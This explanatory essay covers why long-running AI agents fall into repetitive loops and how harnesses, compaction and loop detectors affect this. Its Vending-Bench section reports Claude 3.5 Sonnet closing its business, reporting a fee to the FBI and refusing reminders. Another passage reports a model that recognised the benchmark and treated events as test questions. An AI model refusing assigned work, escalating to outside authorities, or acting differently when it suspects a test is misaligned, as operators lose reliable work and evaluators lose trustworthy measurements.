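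Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went off course.

The trouble usually began when an agent read that its goods would arrive on a certain day and tried to stock the machine that morning, before the delivery came. The second agent reported an error, and the first treated the short delay as a serious problem. Whenever a model then stopped using its tools, the harness sent the same one-line reminder to continue the mission.

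The models responded to this reminder in different ways. In one run, o3-mini called no tool for about 1,300 messages. It kept announcing, in nearly the same words, that it would move on to the next day, but never wrote the tool call in the correct format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI. It answered later reminders with increasingly strange refusals and ended with an empty message. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

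Only the o3-mini run resembles a repetition loop. The same reminder preceded all three outcomes, so its repetition alone can't explain them, though it may have helped keep o3-mini in its loop. A harness message such as "you described a tool call but did not make one" might have ended the loop by giving the model new information.

### Did a full context cause the failures?

Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day the model stopped selling. The table gives averages over the runs.

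| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, and the paper concludes that a growing input cannot be the sole cause of the failures. However, without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation across the other eight is 0.81. Even the higher correlation would not show that a full memory causes failure, because both columns count simulated days. A model that sends many messages per day takes fewer days both to fill its memory and to reach the limit of 2,000 messages.

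The cap on memory is better evidence because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context stopped growing around day 51, but the model kept selling for another 51 days on average. Growing length therefore can't explain why the model eventually stopped selling. After weeks of routine, the same 30,000 tokens might still hold many more near-identical messages than before, but the study did not measure this.

Two further tests used GPT-4o mini. It did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, although results varied a lot between runs. Removing the daily fee did not increase sales either. The agent often kept waiting for the next day, perhaps because waiting was now free.

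### Results from 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may now cheat the agent or go out of business, and the agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Few tests last this long. Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) lists 2,000 turns for it, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown. The table gives average year-end bank balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

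| Model | Final balance (rounded) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

In the original test, all models used their tools much less after about 120 days. The best models in the new test use them at a steady rate all year. This is good evidence that long runs no longer have to end in a breakdown, although the better note-taking tools may explain part of the improvement.

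A low balance doesn't always mean a model got stuck. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model recognised the benchmark and treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as test questions. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The leading models also have room to improve for reasons unrelated to loops. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best model's balance.

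### Gemini's repeated actions in Pokémon

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes another kind of decline, which occurred as the model played the video game Pokémon Blue. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints the report's description of the harness. The model received a screenshot and data from the game's memory, and the harness turned its choices into button presses. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced these actions in the context, and every 1,000 turns, the harness compressed the summaries too. Another instance of Gemini read the same context every 25 turns and pointed out mistakes.

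Once the context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) contrasts this with Gemini's excellent scores at finding facts in very long texts. Both can be true because a model can find any line in its history and still give that history too much weight when choosing an action.

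Google's remark describes a tendency but gives no rate, and it does not separate repetition from length. A Pokémon player walks the same corridors and fights similar battles many times, so a longer history also contains more repeated actions. The behaviour is consistent with either context rot or the copying of earlier tool calls that Gumaan measured in small models.

### Signs of a loop in terminal agents

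Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, looked for warning signs in agents that work by typing commands. They counted a run as looping if the agent repeated identical or equivalent actions without making progress. For each action they calculated an entropy from the probabilities of its tokens. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options:

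$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Action entropy is lower when an agent's next action is more predictable. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, while options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.06. In runs that later looped, action entropy drifted below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

The researchers detect this drift by using the Mann–Whitney U test to compare a sliding window of recent entropies with a baseline from runs without loops. The test pairs each recent value with each baseline value and counts the pairs in which the recent value is lower. Ten recent values and 100 baseline values make 1,000 pairs. If nothing has changed, the recent value should be lower in about 500 of them. A count of 950 would be very unlikely by chance.

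They then tried two remedies. One raises the temperature to make the agent's actions more varied, and the other replaces the history with a summary. The table shows the percentage of runs that looped.

| Model | No remedy | Adaptive temperature | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7 | 22.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7 | 8.2 | 9.6 |

Adaptive temperature removed 40 per cent of the larger model's loops but only 14 per cent of the smaller one's. Summaries removed 30 and 8 per cent, respectively. Duan, Shieh and colleagues still prefer summaries because summaries better preserved the accuracy of strong models.

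The gradual fall in entropy fits self-reinforcement, but it could also occur because the task has become routine. The agent that polls a server should grow more certain of its next check while the job is pending, so falling entropy would trigger a false alarm.

### Loops caused by the program around the model

Some loops exist because the harness calls the model again whenever its output fails to meet a condition. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call them infinite agentic loops and searched for them in 6,549 public code repositories. Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses a program without running it:

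1. It records where the program calls a model or a tool, adds to the history, or sets a limit.
2. It connects these points in a graph, including connections that an agent framework makes behind the scenes, and looks for cycles.
3. It keeps cycles that can repeatedly make costly calls or enlarge the stored history, and checks whether a limit applies to the whole cycle.
4. A language model, GPT-5.5, filters out likely false alarms.

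The program analysis produced 340 candidates, and the language model reduced them to 74. Hou and colleagues reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

| Cause of the loop | Failures |
|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 |
| Messages that trigger the agent again | 7 |
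| Delegation or evaluation that restarts an agent | 5 |

The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of those searched. The true share is probably higher, because a comparison with other methods found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan also can't detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons invisible in the code. However, "confirmed" means that reviewers found a cycle without an effective limit, not that they saw it run forever. Many such programs may nearly always stop because the model soon gives an acceptable answer.

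In the LiteRAG project, a planner calls a model for a plan until the program can read the result. If the plan is malformed, the program discards the error and calls the model again. If the request doesn't change and the sampler is greedy, the model will write the same malformed plan every time, even if the context contains no repeated text.

When the model in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA returns an empty reply, the harness adds a user message asking for a real output and tries again. The message stays in the history, so after 300 empty replies the context would contain 300 copies of it. The harness both causes the loop and supplies the repetition. Hou and colleagues judge that 19 of the 68 failures could fill the context window by adding to the history on each pass.

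The agent frameworks let developers limit steps and turns, but a limit works only if it covers the whole cycle. A cap of ten turns on one agent doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default limits for whole cycles, and that developers also cap retries and the size of the history. A cap stops the waste but doesn't complete the task. In the polling example, the harness could enforce the 400-check limit so the model wouldn't have to count the checks.

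### Compaction and the cost of a long history

Harnesses usually compact a history to save money and stay within size limits, not to prevent loops. A model processes its whole context at every step, so the total number of tokens processed grows with the square of the number of steps. In the polling example, the context reaches 33,200 tokens after 300 checks, by which point the model has processed about 5.4 million tokens in total. A key-value cache makes this processing cheaper but does not shorten the context.

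*GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work out where a street image was taken, measured this growth. Gemini 3 Flash's median input rose from 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the 40th, and the median episode used 649,000 input tokens in total. In the main test, 93 episodes ended because a request exceeded the provider's size limit. The developers therefore tried adding a second model that writes a short account of the exploration so far. The main model receives this account instead of the full text history, along with the most important images.

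Compaction could weaken a loop by removing the copies that sustain it. But it also removes the evidence that the agent has already tried something. *DeLoop* measured the overall effect with Qwen3-8B on 300 programming-style tasks, with compaction at 4,096 tokens. *DeLoop* (2026) gives these percentages:

| What the harness keeps | Tasks with a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 29.0 | 31.7 |
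| Standard rolling summary | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| Summary modelled on Claude's | 50.3 | 26.3 |
| Summary with a ledger of instructions | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| Summary with a trace of actions | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| Truncated history | 65.3 | 18.0 |

Every kind of summary made loops far more common, and cutting off old turns without a summary increased them the most. This agrees with Gumaan's finding that deleting a failed call led to more repetition than keeping it. But lost records may not fully explain the loops, because the summary that included a trace of past actions was hardly better than the others, even though the agent should be able to see from the trace what it has tried.

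These results seem to contradict those of Duan, Shieh and colleagues, who found fewer loops with summaries, but timing may explain the difference. Duan, Shieh and colleagues propose summarizing in response to the warning signal, when the context already consists largely of predictable actions and a summary loses less. In *DeLoop*, compaction occurred in about 95 per cent of tasks, whether or not the agent was having difficulty. The limit of 4,096 tokens is also very low, so the harness may have removed details that the agent still needed. Production harnesses usually let the context grow much longer before compacting it, and the loss might be smaller with a limit of 100,000 tokens.

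The polling agent's context is easy to summarize well, because "300 checks, all pending" replaces 30,000 tokens with almost no loss. The summary must also keep the job number, the port and the limit of 400. An agent that has tried twelve different repairs needs a much longer summary, because it may repeat any repair the summary leaves out.

### What LOCA-bench measured

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) compared several ways of managing an agent's context. It adapted 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website and entering them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of information the agent had to search grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 75 test cases at each length. Accuracy fell from 96 to 15 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 72 to 21 per cent for GPT-5.2. A program generated the added material from templates,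 so some of this decline may come from competition between similar records as well as from length.

Three of the methods remove text once the history exceeds a threshold:

- Clearing tool results deletes old tool calls and their output, in this test half of them at a time. The agent may then have to request the same data again.
- Clearing reasoning deletes the model's earlier working, including its reasons for rejecting an approach.
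- Compaction replaces the whole history with a summary that the model writes.

The other methods give the agent more control. With context awareness, the agent sees how much context space is left after each call, and a memory tool lets it save notes to files. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the final result. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with 128,000 tokens of information.

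| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clearing tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clearing reasoning | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Context awareness | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Memory tool | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each of the 75 tasks is worth 1.3 points, so compaction gained two tasks each for DeepSeek and Gemini and lost two for GPT-5.2. These differences are too small to mean much. The deletion threshold was 200,000 tokens for Gemini and GPT-5.2, whose normal runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens, so many of their runs probably never reached it. Compaction let DeepSeek's runs grow from 191,000 to almost 1.5 million tokens in total. Some of that extra work could have been repetition, which accuracy doesn't measure.

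Programmatic tool calling has the strongest support, with gains of 9 to 13 points for these models. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 34 to 40 per cent with the researchers' version and to 49 per cent with Anthropic's own. However, the same model solved only 27 per cent in Anthropic's complete agent framework, a more elaborate harness. It launched many helper agents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself in a context full of useless reports.

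The polling task suits programmatic tool calling particularly well. A short program could check the job once a minute and return either "ready" or, after 400 checks, "still pending". The limit keeps the program from becoming another infinite loop. The 300 replies would never enter the context, so they couldn't influence the model's predictions, and the program would count them exactly.

*LOCA-bench* does not report how often agents looped, but one of its typical failures was almost the opposite, with an agent stopping too early. The agent had to search a shop's entire catalogue, but it stopped after finding no match in the first 100 of more than 200 products. Zeng and colleagues found that agents explored less as the context grew. A harness that blocks similar repeated calls could make this failure worse, because the call for page two of a catalogue looks very similar to the call for page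 one.

### Loop detectors and varied wording

The simplest loop detector stores each tool call and raises an alarm after a set number of identical calls in a row, for example five. If it ignores timestamps to catch near-copies, it also flags every polling task. Comparing the results as well doesn't fix this, because a slow job can correctly return "pending" 300 times. Whether repetition is useful depends on the task, so the harness needs a separate limit for calls that are meant to repeat.

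Duan, Shieh and colleagues write that once a detector flags a loop, the usual responses are to limit repeated actions, shorten the history or end the run. Ending the run saves money but may discard hours of useful work. Blocking an action can lead the model to try a trivial variation of it, as happened when Gumaan blocked a small model's failed calls.

A harness can also vary the format of repeated messages. One reply might read "Job 5521: pending" and the next "At 14:07 the server had not finished job 5521". This shortens the exact matches available to an induction head, which should make a call that merely continues the pattern less probable. Varying the format preserves the facts but makes the transcript longer and harder for other programs to read. Another reason for caution is that additional text in each message disrupted a model's count in Serval's experiments.

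Rewording the replies is unlikely to remove the pattern. Many-shot steering works with examples that share no wording, and 300 differently phrased replies would still each be followed by another check. *LOCA-bench* did not include rewording. A useful comparison would give one group of agents identical replies, a second group reworded replies of the same length, and a third a program that hides the replies, then measure how often each group acts on "ready".

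### Copies as both cause and effect

A stuck agent fills its context with repeated text, so failed runs will contain more repetition even if the repetition does no harm. Suppose that 20 of 100 agents have the wrong password for a server. Their contexts fill with the same error message and all 20 fail, while the other 80 finish after a few calls. Repetition predicts failure perfectly here, but the wrong password caused both. The repetition might still do harm by keeping an agent from looking for the correct password, though the failure rate alone isn't enough to tell.

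In the Vending-Bench transcripts, a misread delivery date came before the long series of similar messages, so repetition did not start the trouble. Repetition may have prolonged it, since human players would probably have checked the inventory again later. The published excerpts come mainly from the worst and best runs, so they are useful for following the order of events but not for estimating how common each kind of failure is.

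Differences in length between runs with and without loops are also hard to interpret, because looping makes a run longer and a longer run has more opportunities to loop. Long runs could therefore be more likely to contain a loop even if the chance of entering one were the same at every step. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, about 10 per cent of runs would have looped within 100 steps and 63 per cent within 1,000.

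Researchers could test whether repetition keeps an agent stuck by saving a stuck agent's transcript and continuing it from the same point in three versions, with the same tools and task. One version would keep all the repeated text, another would replace the copies with varied text of equal length, and a third would keep a single copy and a count of the repeats. If agents recovered equally often with the repeated text and the varied text, repetition would not be what kept them stuck. If they recovered only after receiving something they lacked, such as a password, the loop would be a symptom of a problem that rewording the transcript could not solve.
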